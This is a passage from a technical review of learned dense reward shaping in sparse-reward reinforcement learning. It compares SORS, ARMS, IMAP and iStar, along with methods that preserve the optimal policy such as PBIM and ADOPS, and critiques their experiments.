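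However, the definition is too strict. Memarian and colleagues require the two rewards to rank trajectories of every length the same way, which would force a perfect substitute for a pass/fail reward to be just as sparse as the original. The proof relies only on comparisons between trajectories that start in the same state, and these trajectories should be complete. (If every step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal adds nothing, a trajectory cut off after one step would otherwise beat every trajectory that reaches the goal.) Requiring the same ranking only for complete trajectories from the same state allows dense rewards. For example, potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero leaves the order of those trajectories unchanged.

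This weaker condition is an inference from the proof, not part of the published theorem, but it considerably strengthens the case for replacement. It implies that a dense reward with exactly the same optimal policies as the original can exist even for a pass/fail task, although it doesn't guarantee that training on sampled pairs will find one.

Memarian and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why an equivalent reward would be easier to learn from. The first is that a deep network may identify features of good behaviour that a person could not write down. The second is that the method assigns credit twice, once when it fits the reward to the rankings and again when the policy's Q-function learns from that reward, while an ordinary agent assigns credit only in the Q-function step.

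### Why not use the learned reward as a potential

Memarian and colleagues could have kept the stronger guarantee by using SORS's learned function as the potential Φ and adding the discounted change in Φ to the original reward. This would have preserved the best policies whether or not the rankings were accurate. They decided against it because, they argued, the effects of a potential can be "learned away" over time.

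Wiewiora's equivalence result shows that a shaping potential acts like a set of starting Q-values. With a learning rate of 0.1, a Q-learner keeps 90% of the old Q-value at each update and takes the other 10% from new experience. About 12% of the starting value is left after 20 updates, and about 0.5% after 50. In practice the starting value fades more slowly, because the new experience includes the estimated value of the next state, which has a starting value of its own. A learned reward that replaces the original doesn't fade, because it enters every update.

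The objection is strongest when rewards are very sparse. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every original reward is zero, so its updates gradually erase the guidance from the potential without replacing it with anything better. But this fading can also help the agent explore. Wiewiora points out that in a deterministic environment, Q-values that start too high reduce the time needed to find a goal from exponential to polynomial in the number of states and actions. Each unrewarded attempt lowers the value of the action the agent just tried, which steers it towards actions it has tried less.

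Even with a perfect potential, the speed of learning can depend heavily on the Q-table's initial values, which have nothing to do with the task. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the optimal value function as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid world. Every optimal action then has a shaped value of exactly zero, and every other action has a lower one. If the Q-table starts at zero, an optimal action looks no better than an untried one, so the agent has to try the bad actions to rule them out. If the table starts slightly below zero, the first optimal action the agent tries immediately rises above the rest. Adjusting the potential can have the same effect as adjusting the table.

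These arguments do not fully settle the question for SORS. Wiewiora's proof covers agents that keep a table of Q-values, and he thought potential-based shaping might still help in continuous state spaces, where Memarian and colleagues ran their experiments. A learned reward is also an odd choice of potential, because it describes one step, while the ideal potential sums up all the reward still to come. The fading comes with the guarantee, because the original task remains once the potential has worn off. A learned reward that never wears off lacks this safeguard if it is wrong. Memarian and colleagues did not test a version of SORS with a potential, so their choice is supported only by argument, not by an experimental comparison.

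### SORS on six delayed tasks

Memarian and colleagues tested whether the learned reward speeds up learning by comparing SORS with two other agents on the six delayed MuJoCo tasks. One of these agents trained on the delayed reward and the other on the original step-by-step reward. All three used soft actor-critic with the same settings. Each agent trained for a million steps, with five runs per task from different random seeds. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers ran one trajectory with the current policy and recorded its return.

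SORS learned faster than the delayed-reward agent on all six tasks. On every task except HalfCheetah, it also roughly matched the agent with the step-by-step reward in learning speed and final performance, and on Swimmer it ended up with a better policy. SORS thus recovered most of the performance lost to the delay by using the same delayed rewards differently. This is the best single piece of evidence for replacing the original reward. However, Memarian and colleagues published learning curves without final scores, so the size of the gains is hard to determine, and they evaluated each checkpoint on a single trajectory, which gives a noisy measurement.

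The delay may also exaggerate the benefit of ranking. A delayed reward depends on earlier steps that the state does not record, so a Q-function based only on the state and action cannot predict it accurately. The SORS network computes a reward from the state and action alone, which removes this problem regardless of the loss used to train it. Any other method that turned the lump sums into a reward for each step would do the same. Memarian and colleagues did not compare SORS with any such method, so the experiment supports using a dense substitute more clearly than it supports ranking.

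Adding the delayed reward to the learned one would have the same problem. The Q-function still could not predict part of the sum, so its training would be noisier. This argument is an inference, but it is one of the better reasons to leave out the original reward entirely when it is delayed. It is weaker for a reward that the current state and action fully determine, such as a reward of 1 for opening a door.

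Memarian and colleagues took the Swimmer result as support for their hypothesis that some rewards are more informative than even the true dense reward. A more mundane explanation is the discount factor. Swimmer is a chain of three sticks rewarded at each step for its speed, and in *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer*, Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues (2022) traced the poor scores of standard algorithms on it to discounting. With the usual γ of 0.99, rewards late in a 1,000-step episode have almost no weight, so an agent does best to throw its tail forward for an early burst of speed and stay stuck afterwards. Deep reinforcement learning typically scored barely 100, while evolutionary methods, which optimize the undiscounted total, easily passed 300. After Franceschetti and colleagues raised γ to 0.9999, soft actor-critic and three other standard algorithms also passed 300.

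If the SORS comparison used the usual discount factor, the agent with the true dense reward was at a disadvantage that changing the discount factor would have removed. SORS's win would also not fit the theorem well. Franceschetti and colleagues argue that standard agents on Swimmer find the behaviour with the best discounted return, which isn't the one with the best total return. An agent that reached a better total may have done so because its learned reward departed from the discounted ranking, rather than because it expressed that ranking more clearly.

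Memarian and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not strictly meet the theorem's conditions. The reward network learned from a sample of pairs, so it was not guaranteed to order every pair correctly. The theorem also assumes a reward that depends on the current state and action, while a delayed reward depends on up to 20 steps. Still, the results show that a roughly correct ranking can be good enough, at least on tasks where the agent gets plenty of trajectories with different returns.

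### From best policies to equilibria

With several agents, there is usually no single best policy to preserve. How well an agent's policy works depends on what the others do, and the others are learning too. If two agents meet in a narrow corridor, one should step aside only if the other keeps going. An agent's policy is a best response if no other policy would do better against the other agents' fixed policies. If every agent's policy is a best response to the others, the policies form a Nash equilibrium, and no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. The corridor has two such equilibria, one in which the first agent steps aside and one in which the second does.

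Abboud and Gal adapted the theorem of Memarian and colleagues to ARMS, their multi-agent version of SORS. They fix the policies of all agents but one, so the remaining agent faces a single-agent problem in which the other agents are part of the environment. The state includes the other agents' histories, since those agents may act on what they observed earlier. If this environment is deterministic, the theorem applies, and replacing the agent's reward with a total-order equivalent one leaves its best responses unchanged. If this holds for every agent, whatever policies the others follow, the set of Nash equilibria also stays the same, because in a Nash equilibrium each agent's policy is a best response to the others.

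The theorem assumes that the other agents choose their actions deterministically, since an agent that acts at random makes the environment random for everyone else. But ARMS agents sample their actions from probability distributions during training. Preserving the equilibria also doesn't help the agents reach a good one. Two agents could get stuck in a poor equilibrium that neither can improve on alone, and an equivalent reward would leave it in place. Abboud and Gal present the theorem as motivation for their design, not as a guarantee about the trained network.

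The ARMS experiments used a grid simulator called POGEMA. The training map was 20 by 20 cells, with obstacles on 30% of them, and held 8, 16 or 32 agents. A path planner computed a route to each agent's goal, and waypoints along the route earned the agent rewards. Each agent saw the 11-by-11 area around it, including the waypoints. Whenever an agent reached its goal, it received a new one, until 256 steps had passed.

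All agents shared one policy network and one reward network, so each agent's experience helped train the reward for the rest. Abboud and Gal used the standard learning algorithms IPPO, in which each agent estimates values from its own observations, and MAPPO, which trains a central value function with information from all agents. For each algorithm, they compared ARMS with the delayed reward alone and with the delayed reward plus a potential based on Manhattan distance, the number of horizontal and vertical moves to the goal, ignoring obstacles.

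With IPPO, the agents accumulated these amounts of original reward by the end of training, averaged over ten runs:

| Agents | Delay (steps) | Delayed reward only | With distance potential | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 20 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 32 | 20 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |
| 16 | 10 | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 16 | 30 | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |

The advantage of ARMS over the delayed reward alone grew with the delay, from 39% at 10 steps to 78% at 20 and 136% at 30. ARMS agents with a 30-step delay collected more than agents without ARMS did with a 10-step delay. With IPPO, the number of agents made less difference, and the advantage was 90% for 8 agents, 78% for 16 and 103% for 32. With MAPPO, the advantage was largest for 16 and 32 agents. At a 10-step delay, MAPPO without shaping stayed fairly close to ARMS.

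ARMS had no advantage when the reward came at every step, as Abboud and Gal expected. This suggests that the learned reward helps by undoing the delay rather than by improving on the original dense reward, which makes the hopeful reading of the Swimmer result less likely.

ARMS also beat potential-based shaping in every row of the table, but the potential was a weak baseline. It used Manhattan distance, which ignores walls, even though nearly a third of the map's cells are blocked and the agents could already see waypoints along a better route. A fairer test would use a learned potential, or at least the true length of the route. The totals also count waypoints rather than goals reached. In these runs, which had little exploration, the ARMS agents scored highly while oscillating and almost never reaching their goals.

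The researchers then trained agents with more exploration and moved them to 50 unseen maps, 40 random and 10 maze-like. The ARMS agents generally gathered reward faster than the others, and they collided less. With IPPO and 32 agents, ARMS had 4.3 collisions per time step, compared with 6.6 for the distance potential and 7.8 for the delayed reward alone. With 8 agents, the figures were 1.1, 1.4 and 1.4. The original reward contains no penalty for collisions, but a blocked agent reaches fewer waypoints, so trajectories with many collisions tend to rank lower.

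Abboud and Gal also show the learned reward at each step of two sample routes. It rises when the agent moves straight towards its goal and turns negative when the agent passes right beside another agent. The shorter route totals 0.20 and the longer one 0.22. Abboud and Gal take this as a sign that short routes yield more reward, which can be true only if the time saved counts, since the agent can start collecting reward from its next goal sooner.

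### Reading a reward off value functions

IMAP also trains a team of agents on a learned reward alone, but it obtains that reward differently. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of a paper that they later revised and renamed, learn a Q-function and a value function from the rankings and compute the reward as the difference:

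r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

Here s′ is the next state. Q(s, a) includes the value of this step and everything after it, and γV(s′) includes only what comes after, so the difference is what this step contributes. If Q(s, a) is 0.9, V(s′) is 0.8 and γ is 0.99, the reward is 0.9 − 0.792, or 0.108. When the next state is random, the formula uses the average of V(s′) over the possible next states.

Training uses the same Bradley–Terry loss as SORS, with these differences summed to give the return of a trajectory. The value function is not free to take any form. Bui and colleagues train it to match a smoothed maximum of the Q-values,

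V(s) = β log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/β)

where β sets the amount of smoothing. Each step's reward therefore depends partly on the estimated worth of actions that the agent could have taken but didn't.

A little algebra makes the effect clearer. Add up the discounted rewards over an episode, with a value of zero at the end, and regroup the terms:

R(τ) = V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)]

The learned return is the value of the starting state plus the sum of the actions' discounted advantages. When two episodes start in the same state, the loss raises the total advantage of the actions in the better episode and lowers it in the worse one.

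Bui and colleagues argue that learning a reward through Q-values accounts for how actions change later states, while predicting it directly from states and actions does not. Their claim is that Q-values make learning easier, not that they let the model express more. They note that each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function and vice versa, so both forms can fit the same rankings. They also prove that the reward implied by the Q-function preserves the optimal policies if the comparisons meet certain conditions on noise and coverage. A fixed win/loss rule does not meet those conditions.

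IMAP also splits the reward among the agents. Each agent i has its own functions qᵢ and vᵢ, and weighted sums of these give the team's Q and V. In standard MAPPO, every agent learns from the same team advantage, so if one unit charges off alone and dies but its team still wins, the update can reinforce the charge. IMAP instead trains each agent's policy on a separate reward computed from qᵢ and vᵢ, while the central value function still learns from the team's reward.

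The comparisons do not determine how the team's total reward is split among the agents, because only the total has to fit the ranking. In the revised version, Bui and colleagues showed this on a small relay task in which two agents make four yes-or-no decisions and succeed only if all four are right. They shifted the agents' individual functions in ways that cancelled out in the total. This left the team's reward and its fit to the rankings unchanged, but it could change the directions in which the individual policies would update. The agents' separate signals therefore depend partly on how the networks happen to divide the total.

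The main test was SMACv2, a set of battles from the computer game StarCraft II in which the learning agents each control one unit. Bui and colleagues switched off the usual rewards for damage and kills, so the agents learned only from the outcome of each battle. Training lasted ten million steps with five random seeds. In the battles between two armies of ten units, the average win rates were:

| Army | Terminal reward only | Directly predicted reward | Q/V reward, shared signal | Q/V reward, separate signals |
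|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 0.0% | 21.4% | 31.7% | 33.6% |
| Terran | 23.1% | 28.2% | 36.2% | 38.2% |
| Zerg | 10.4% | 21.0% | 26.2% | 27.8% |

Comparing the first two columns comes closest to testing replacement itself. Both use MAPPO, but the first trains on the terminal reward and the second on a dense reward learned from rankings of the same outcomes. The dense reward performs better with all three armies, and for Protoss it raises the win rate from zero to about one battle in five. Because the battles are pass/fail tasks, these results are more directly relevant to sparse rewards than those from the delayed MuJoCo tasks. However, the ranking method only works if some battles are won.

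Moving from the directly predicted reward to the Q/V reward adds 5 to 10 percentage points. Both versions use the same comparisons, send the same kind of signal to every agent and follow the same schedule for updates from labels. But the Q/V version also does additional optimisation to train the value function, so the gain cannot be attributed to the form of the reward alone. Separate signals then add only 1.6 to 2.0 points, less than the standard deviation between runs. Bui and colleagues say they compare complete configurations and do not attribute each gain to one mechanism. None of the configurations gives the policy both the terminal reward and the learned reward, so the table shows that replacing the original reward works better than using it alone, but not that it works better than keeping both.

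Better ranking doesn't obviously explain the gain from the Q/V form. After training, Bui and colleagues had both reward models order 2,000 new pairs of trajectories for each of three tasks. In the five-against-five Protoss battle, the Q/V model ordered 85.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 84.1% for the direct model. The figures were 85.1% and 82.8% in the Terran battle, and 89.1% and 81.2% on a version of Hopper with the joints divided among several agents. These are averages over only three seeds, and many of the pairs share trajectories. If the small differences in the two battles are typical, how a reward model distributes reward over the steps may matter more to the policy than a percentage point or two of ranking accuracy.

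The Q-functions were also less useful on their own than as a source of rewards. Another version, Online-IPL, learned Q and V from rankings but trained its policy to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high estimated advantages. It won 9.4% of the ten-against-ten Protoss battles, less than half the rate of an agent trained on a directly predicted reward.

IMAP also did well on continuous control. Bui and colleagues tested it on four multi-agent MuJoCo tasks in which each agent received a single reward at the end of an episode. On HalfCheetah, IMAP with separate signals reached an average return of 3,854, compared with 2,479 for the directly predicted reward and 1,824 for the terminal reward alone. On Hopper, the three returns were 361, 297 and 189, and the three methods ranked in the same order on Reacher and Swimmer.

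In one variant, the ranking also drew on a small language model, Qwen-4B, which read summaries of the battles and judged which had gone better, considering factors like coordination and unnecessary losses as well as the result. This raised the win rate from 33.6% to 37.8% in the ten-against-ten Protoss battle and from 46.8% to 55.5% in the five-against-five Terran battle, but left it unchanged in the ten-against-ten Terran battle. The gains are plausible because a judge with more information can distinguish between defeats that a win/loss reward treats as equal. But the learned reward then reflects the language model's opinion of good play as well as the original task, so a theorem about matching the original ranking no longer applies.

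The revised version also compares IMAP with three methods, AREL, STAS and TAR², that divide the final return among time steps and agents instead of ranking trajectories. The comparison used SMACLite, a lightweight version of the StarCraft battles, and measured average return:

| Battle | Terminal reward only | AREL | STAS | TAR² | IMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 3.43 | 9.40 | 9.95 | 13.24 | 13.64 |
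| 3s_vs_5z | 4.42 | 7.61 | 9.22 | 9.60 | 9.98 |
| 3s5z | 8.45 | 19.15 | 19.82 | 19.91 | 19.75 |

All four dense rewards far outperformed the terminal reward. IMAP had the highest average in two battles and TAR² in the third, but the gap between them was always smaller than the standard deviation across runs. In these battles, learning the dense reward from rankings therefore made little difference compared with the best way of dividing up the return.

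## The case for keeping the original reward alongside the learned one

SORS and IMAP never train the policy on the original reward, the one signal that defines the task. An agent that opens the door has done what the task asks, however badly the reward network has misjudged the steps that led there. The obvious compromise is to train the policy on both rewards:

r_total(s, a) = r(s, a) + λ r̂(s, a)

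Here r is the original reward, r̂ is the learned dense reward and λ is a weight that the designer chooses.

Adding the two rewards limits the damage from a wrong ranking. Suppose trajectory A's original return is higher than B's by d, but the reward network wrongly gives B a learned return higher by e. The learned reward alone favours B however large d is, whereas the sum favours A as long as d is larger than λe. In the key-and-door task, opening the door on the 20th step instead of the 40th adds 0.15 to the original return. If the network wrongly gives the slower route a learned return higher by 2, the sum still favours the faster route when λ is 0.05, because the error adds only 0.1 to the slower route's total. When λ is 0.1, the error adds 0.2 and the sum favours the slower route.

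In a weighted sum of the original and learned rewards, the original reward most reliably corrects the network's ranking mistakes when two trajectories have very different outcomes, which is where those mistakes do the most harm. If the network ranks every pair correctly, so does the sum, for any positive weight the designer picks. The theorem that Memarian and colleagues use to justify replacing the original reward then also applies to the sum.

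### Adding a ranked reward to the environment's reward

Minoshima and Arai (2026), in *Autonomous Reward Shaping via Self-Generated Trajectories for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, train the policy on the sum of the environment's reward and a learned dense reward. As in SORS, the agent ranks its own trajectories by the environment's sparse feedback and fits the dense reward to that ranking, but SORS then trains the policy on the learned reward alone.

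They tested the method on MuJoCo tasks with two kinds of delay. In one, the reward arrived every 20 steps, and in the other the agent got a single reward at the end of the episode. The comparison included five other methods:

- PPO, a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small steps, without any added reward
- ICM, a curiosity method that rewards the agent for reaching states it predicted badly
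- RND, a curiosity method that rewards unfamiliar states
- self-imitation learning, in which the agent learns to repeat its own best past decisions
- randomized return decomposition, which learns step rewards that add up to the return

With the 20-step delay, Minoshima and Arai's method learned faster than these baselines and matched or exceeded their final performance on most tasks. With the full delay, it reliably learned policies with high returns, while the baselines tended to learn poor ones.

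The fully delayed result is the more informative of the two. A delayed reward adds noise to the value estimates, but this evidently did not stop the agent from learning, even when the delay lasted the whole episode. The task was still easier than a pass/fail one, because a final reward that measures how far a body has travelled can rank almost any two episodes. Beating the five baselines is good evidence for the learned signal, but none of them trains on a ranked reward alone, so the comparison doesn't show whether the agent would have done just as well without the original reward.

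Minoshima and Arai (2025) used a classifier instead of a ranking in an earlier version of the idea. They presented it in Japanese under a title that translates as *Reinforcement Learning with Successive Reward Improvement by Classifying Trajectories from the Learning Process*. The program labels each trajectory a success or a failure and trains a classifier on the labels while the agent learns. In each state, the agent receives an extra reward equal to the classifier's estimated probability that the state belongs to a successful trajectory.

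The extra reward can also come from sources other than labelled or ranked trajectories. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent*, Ma, Sima and colleagues have a second agent learn to generate it. Whatever the source, the designer has to decide how much weight to give the extra reward.

### How much the learned reward should count

The success classifier makes the difficulty easy to see. Suppose that half of the episodes in which the agent stands at the door with the key end in success, so the classifier pays 0.5 for every step spent there. Opening the door pays the same 0.5 plus the original reward of 1, and it ends the episode. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, the agent has these two options:

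- If it opens the door now, it gets 1 + 0.5λ.
- If it stands at the door for ever, it gets 0.5λ / (1 − 0.99), or 50λ.

When λ, the weight on the learned reward, exceeds about 0.02, the best policy is to wait and never open the door, even though the sum still includes the original reward. The agent receives the original reward once but collects the learned reward at every step, so even a weight that looks small can be too large.

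A weight below 0.02 gives the agent the right incentive but little guidance, because each step at the door adds less than 0.01. That may make no difference next to soft actor-critic's bonus for varied behaviour, so in this example the learned reward may not help much at the weights that are safe.

A designer usually can't calculate the threshold in advance, because it depends on how much reward the network gives in states where the agent can linger, and those rewards change during training. Forbes and colleagues (2024) describe the usual remedy as lowering the weight until the bad behaviour disappears. They object that this can make the extra reward less useful and doesn't, in general, guarantee that the best policies stay the same. The remedy also requires someone to recognise the bad behaviour, which is harder when the agent takes a slightly worse route every time than when it never opens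 the door.

### Step rewards for language-model agents

One way to make weighting easier is to put both signals on the same scale before adding them. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this in iStar, a method for training language models on multi-step tasks. At each step, the model reads the environment's output and writes a response containing its reasoning and chosen action, and the whole response is treated as a single action. The original reward here is the outcome reward, which arrives only at the end of the task.

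iStar learns its dense reward with a second language model, which usually starts as a copy of the agent. The agent attempts the same task eight times, and the program pairs successful attempts with failed ones. The second model then trains on these pairs so that the actions in the successful attempts become more probable and those in the failed ones less so. The reward for a step compares the second model with the agent's previous policy:

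rₜ = β log [π_φ(aₜ) / π_old(aₜ)]

Here π_φ(aₜ) is the probability the second model gives the action, π_old(aₜ) is its probability under the previous policy, and both depend on everything the agent has seen so far. The constant β is 0.05. If the previous policy chose an action with probability 0.2 and the second model gives it 0.4, the reward is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. If the second model gives it 0.1, the reward is about −0.035. If the two probabilities are equal, the reward is zero.

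It may seem odd that a ratio of probabilities can serve as a reward. The reason comes from direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a way of training a language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Suppose each trajectory has some return R(τ), and we want the model that earns the highest return without straying far from the previous policy. If the environment responds deterministically, the solution is to multiply the old probability of each trajectory by a factor that grows with its return:

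π(τ) = π_old(τ) exp(R(τ)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets the price of straying. Solving for the return gives

R(τ) = β log [π(τ) / π_old(τ)] + β log Z

Two attempts at the same task share the same Z, so the last term cancels when we subtract one return from the other. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss on which the second model trains, with τ⁺ for the successful attempt and τ⁻ for the failed one:

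Loss = −log σ(β log [π_φ(τ⁺)/π_old(τ⁺)] − β log [π_φ(τ⁻)/π_old(τ⁻)])

This is a ranking loss on whole trajectories, and one more step splits it into rewards for single actions. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the environment's responses. The environment responds in the same way whichever model chose the action, so its part cancels in the ratio. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

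β log [π_φ(τ) / π_old(τ)] = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

The step rewards therefore add up to an undiscounted return, and the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to that return. Mathematically, the second model has the same role as the reward network in SORS, and the comparisons again constrain only the return.

DPO normally compares the model being trained with a frozen copy of the original, while iStar compares its reward model with the agent's latest policy. This difference matters in long training runs because an action stops earning a reward once the agent chooses it as often as the reward model would.

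### Combining two advantages

iStar doesn't add the step rewards to the outcome reward directly. It turns each into an advantage first and then adds the advantages. In the version based on GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, the formulas are:

- Episode level: A_E = (outcome − mean outcome of the eight attempts) / their standard deviation
- Step level: A_S = (step reward − mean of all step rewards in the eight attempts) / their standard deviation
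- Combined: A = A_E + αA_S

Liu and colleagues set α to 1. If two of the eight attempts succeed, with an outcome of 1 for success and 0 for failure, A_E is 1.73 for every step of a successful attempt and −0.58 for every step of a failed one. The combined advantages are then:

| Attempt | Step reward one standard deviation above average | Step reward one standard deviation below average |
|---|---|---|
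| Successful | 2.73 | 0.73 |
| Failed | 0.42 | −1.58 |

Training makes an action more likely when its advantage is positive. A poor step in a successful attempt still gets some encouragement, but much less than a good one. A good step in a failed attempt also gets some encouragement, though the outcome reward alone would discourage it.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of scale, so the advantages would stay the same if the second model doubled all its step rewards. But it also scales small differences up to the same size as large ones. When the step rewards barely differ, A_S may be mostly noise and still have as much influence as when they differ widely.

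The outcome reward also has no effect when all eight attempts fail. Every outcome then equals the mean, so A_E is zero and the policy update for that task depends only on the learned reward. In a hard task this happens most often at the start of training, and the agent then depends on the learned reward as much as it would if the original had been removed.

### What iStar added in practice

Liu and colleagues tested iStar on two tasks with clear outcomes. In WebShop, the agent searches a simulated online store of over a million products and tries to buy one that fits a customer's instructions. VisualSokoban is a puzzle on a six-by-six grid, shown as an image, in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't undo a push into a corner. Both agents started from Qwen2.5 models with seven billion parameters. The results, in percent, are averages over three runs:

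| Training method | WebShop success | WebShop score | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 47.3 | 14.1 |
| RLOO | 77.4 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| GRPO | 80.1 | 89.3 | 85.6 |
| PRIME | 81.5 | 91.3 | – |
| GiGPO | 84.1 | 91.2 | 85.9 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 | 93.6 | 91.7 |

RLOO uses only the outcome and compares each attempt with the average of the others. PRIME learns a reward for each token, the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step. GiGPO compares actions that different attempts took in exactly the same state.

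Adding iStar to RLOO raised success by 9.1 percentage points on WebShop and 5.4 on VisualSokoban, both well beyond the variation between runs. On WebShop, iStar also reached plain RLOO's score in about half the training. Its lead over GiGPO there is only 2.4 points, less than the standard deviation of either method, so it could be due to chance. With a smaller model of 1.5 billion parameters, a single run with iStar reached 80.5% success on WebShop, compared with 71.9% for RLOO.

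In the VisualSokoban experiment, the agent could process images, but the model that supplied the step rewards could process only text. The second model presumably judged the moves by the agent's written reasoning and not by the board. The rewards clearly helped, but the agent may have been rewarded as much for reasoning that sounds like a successful player's as for good moves.

The ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, come from a single run each:

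| Signals used | WebShop success | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (RLOO) | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| Outcome and the puzzle's own step rewards | – | 87.5 |
| Outcome and learned rewards, added before computing advantages | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| Outcome and learned rewards for each token | 82.0 | 89.1 |
| iStar | 89.1 | 93.0 |

The full method's WebShop figure is 2.6 points above its three-run average, so this run probably exaggerates the differences.

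Liu and colleagues conclude from the third row that credit for intermediate steps should depend on final success, to stop the agent from exploiting the step rewards. But their formula doesn't enforce this, since a good step in a failed attempt can still have a positive advantage. A simpler explanation is that adding the rewards first leaves them at their raw scales, while normalising them separately gives them equal influence. The comparison changes both the stage at which the rewards are combined and their relative weight, so it doesn't show which change mattered.

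The puzzle's own step rewards are also a weak baseline. The agent loses 0.1 points for every step, gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and loses 1 point for pushing it off. Most moves therefore earn the same −0.1 whether they help or not.

Every version in iStar's ablation table keeps the outcome reward, so the table doesn't test whether that reward is needed. That would require a version trained on the step rewards alone. IMAP's experiments include no version that keeps both rewards, so neither set of experiments compares adding the learned reward to the original with replacing the original.

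iStar did less in SOTOPIA, an environment for open-ended conversations in which each agent has a private goal. GPT-4o, another language model, scored how well the agent reached its goal from 0 to 10, and attempts with scores above 6 counted as successes. In the hard scenarios, agents based on Llama 3.1 improved from 7.92 to 8.06 when talking to a copy of themselves and from 6.68 to 7.16 when talking to GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues present these as gains of 14% and 48%, but they are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%.

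The main drawback of the method is the second language model, which takes up memory and has to train alongside the agent. Liu and colleagues suggest merging the two as future work. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, describes ITPO, a related method from March 2026 that needs no separate reward model. ITPO computes a reward for each turn of a conversation from changes in the policy's own log-probabilities. In tutoring and recommendation tasks, it was competitive with separately trained critics while using a fraction of the compute. These results support the general approach but don't replicate iStar's, because the method and tasks are different. Zhang also cautions that a ratio of probabilities is only a proxy for an action's contribution until someone checks it against what happens when the agent acts differently.

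### Conversions that leave the best policy unchanged

Normalising the two signals helps with their scale but doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. A stricter option is to convert the learned reward into a form that provably can't change the best policy before adding it. Potential-based shaping has this guarantee, but it starts from a potential, while a reward network produces a reward. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn an arbitrary reward into a potential-based one. According to Forbes and colleagues, Behboudian and colleagues proved in 2022 that this method protects only the first action of a trajectory, and that later actions can still be wrong under the original reward.

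Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler method, PIES, which lowers the weight of the extra reward step by step until it reaches zero. The agent then trains on the original reward alone, so the best policy is the same as it would be without the extra reward. The method assumes that enough training time remains for the agent to unlearn any bad habits, and that it can keep learning without the extra reward.

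PBIM, which Forbes and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the extra reward throughout training. The agent receives it at every step, and the last step of each episode subtracts the total, adjusted for discounting. The extra return of every complete trajectory is then zero, so the original reward alone determines which trajectory is best. The agent that loiters at the door would lose all the extra reward it collected there when the episode ends.

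The proof assumes that episodes end and that the extra reward for a step doesn't depend on later actions. A reward network whose only inputs are the current state and action meets the second condition if its weights stay fixed during the episode. SORS may violate this condition because it recomputes the rewards of old steps with a network that may since have been trained on the outcome of the same episode.

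Cancelling the extra rewards with a deduction at the end becomes impractical in long episodes. If the discounted sum of the extra rewards is U and the episode lasts N steps, the deduction has to be U/γᴺ⁻¹. With U = 5 and γ = 0.99, that is about 6 after 20 steps and about 115,000 after 1,000 steps, the usual length of a MuJoCo episode. An agent would have great trouble learning anything else from an episode with such a large deduction.

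A more general method, GRM, lets the designer choose a shorter delay before the reward is subtracted. With a delay of one step, the agent gets 0.5 for picking up the key and loses 0.505 on the next step. The deductions stay small, but the agent keeps the reward only briefly.

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found a way to avoid repayment. Their method, ADOPS, adjusts the extra reward only when it would change which actions look better than average. It keeps separate value estimates for the original reward, Q_E and V_E, and for the extra reward, V_I. From these it computes a threshold for each action:

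T = [V_E(s) − Q_E(s, a)] + [V_I(s) − γV_I(s′)]

T is the extra reward that would make an action as good as the policy's average under both rewards together. If the action is worse than average under the original reward, ADOPS caps the extra reward just below T. If the action is average or better under the original reward, ADOPS raises any extra reward below T to T.

Suppose the agent faces the key. Under the original reward, this state has a value of 0.914 and turning away has a value of 0.895. The reward network wrongly adds 0.1 for turning away, and the expected extra reward from either state onward is another 0.5, which becomes 0.495 when discounted by one step. Turning away then looks better than average, with a value of 0.895 + 0.1 + 0.495 = 1.490 compared with 0.914 + 0.5 = 1.414. Capping the extra reward for turning away just below (0.914 − 0.895) + (0.5 − 0.495) = 0.024 brings its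 value just under the average again.

ADOPS doesn't require episodes to end or rewards to be independent of later actions, and it goes beyond potential-based shaping by allowing some trajectories to keep more extra reward than others. It uses knowledge of the task, in the form of the original value estimates, to avoid the limit that Ng, Harada and Russell proved. Its proof assumes that these estimates are accurate and that training doesn't settle on a policy that changing a single action would clearly improve. The accuracy assumption is the weak point, because with a sparse reward the estimates are least accurate early in training, when the agent most needs guidance.

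Forbes and colleagues compared all four methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long episodes and very rare rewards. The extra reward came from RND, and the baseline agent received it without any conversion. PBIM never scored a point. GRM worked best with a delay of one step but still did significantly worse than the baseline. PIES did well at first, then declined sharply as its weight approached zero halfway through training and never recovered. ADOPS scored higher than the baseline, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038) for a variant that phases the adjustment in as the value estimates improve.

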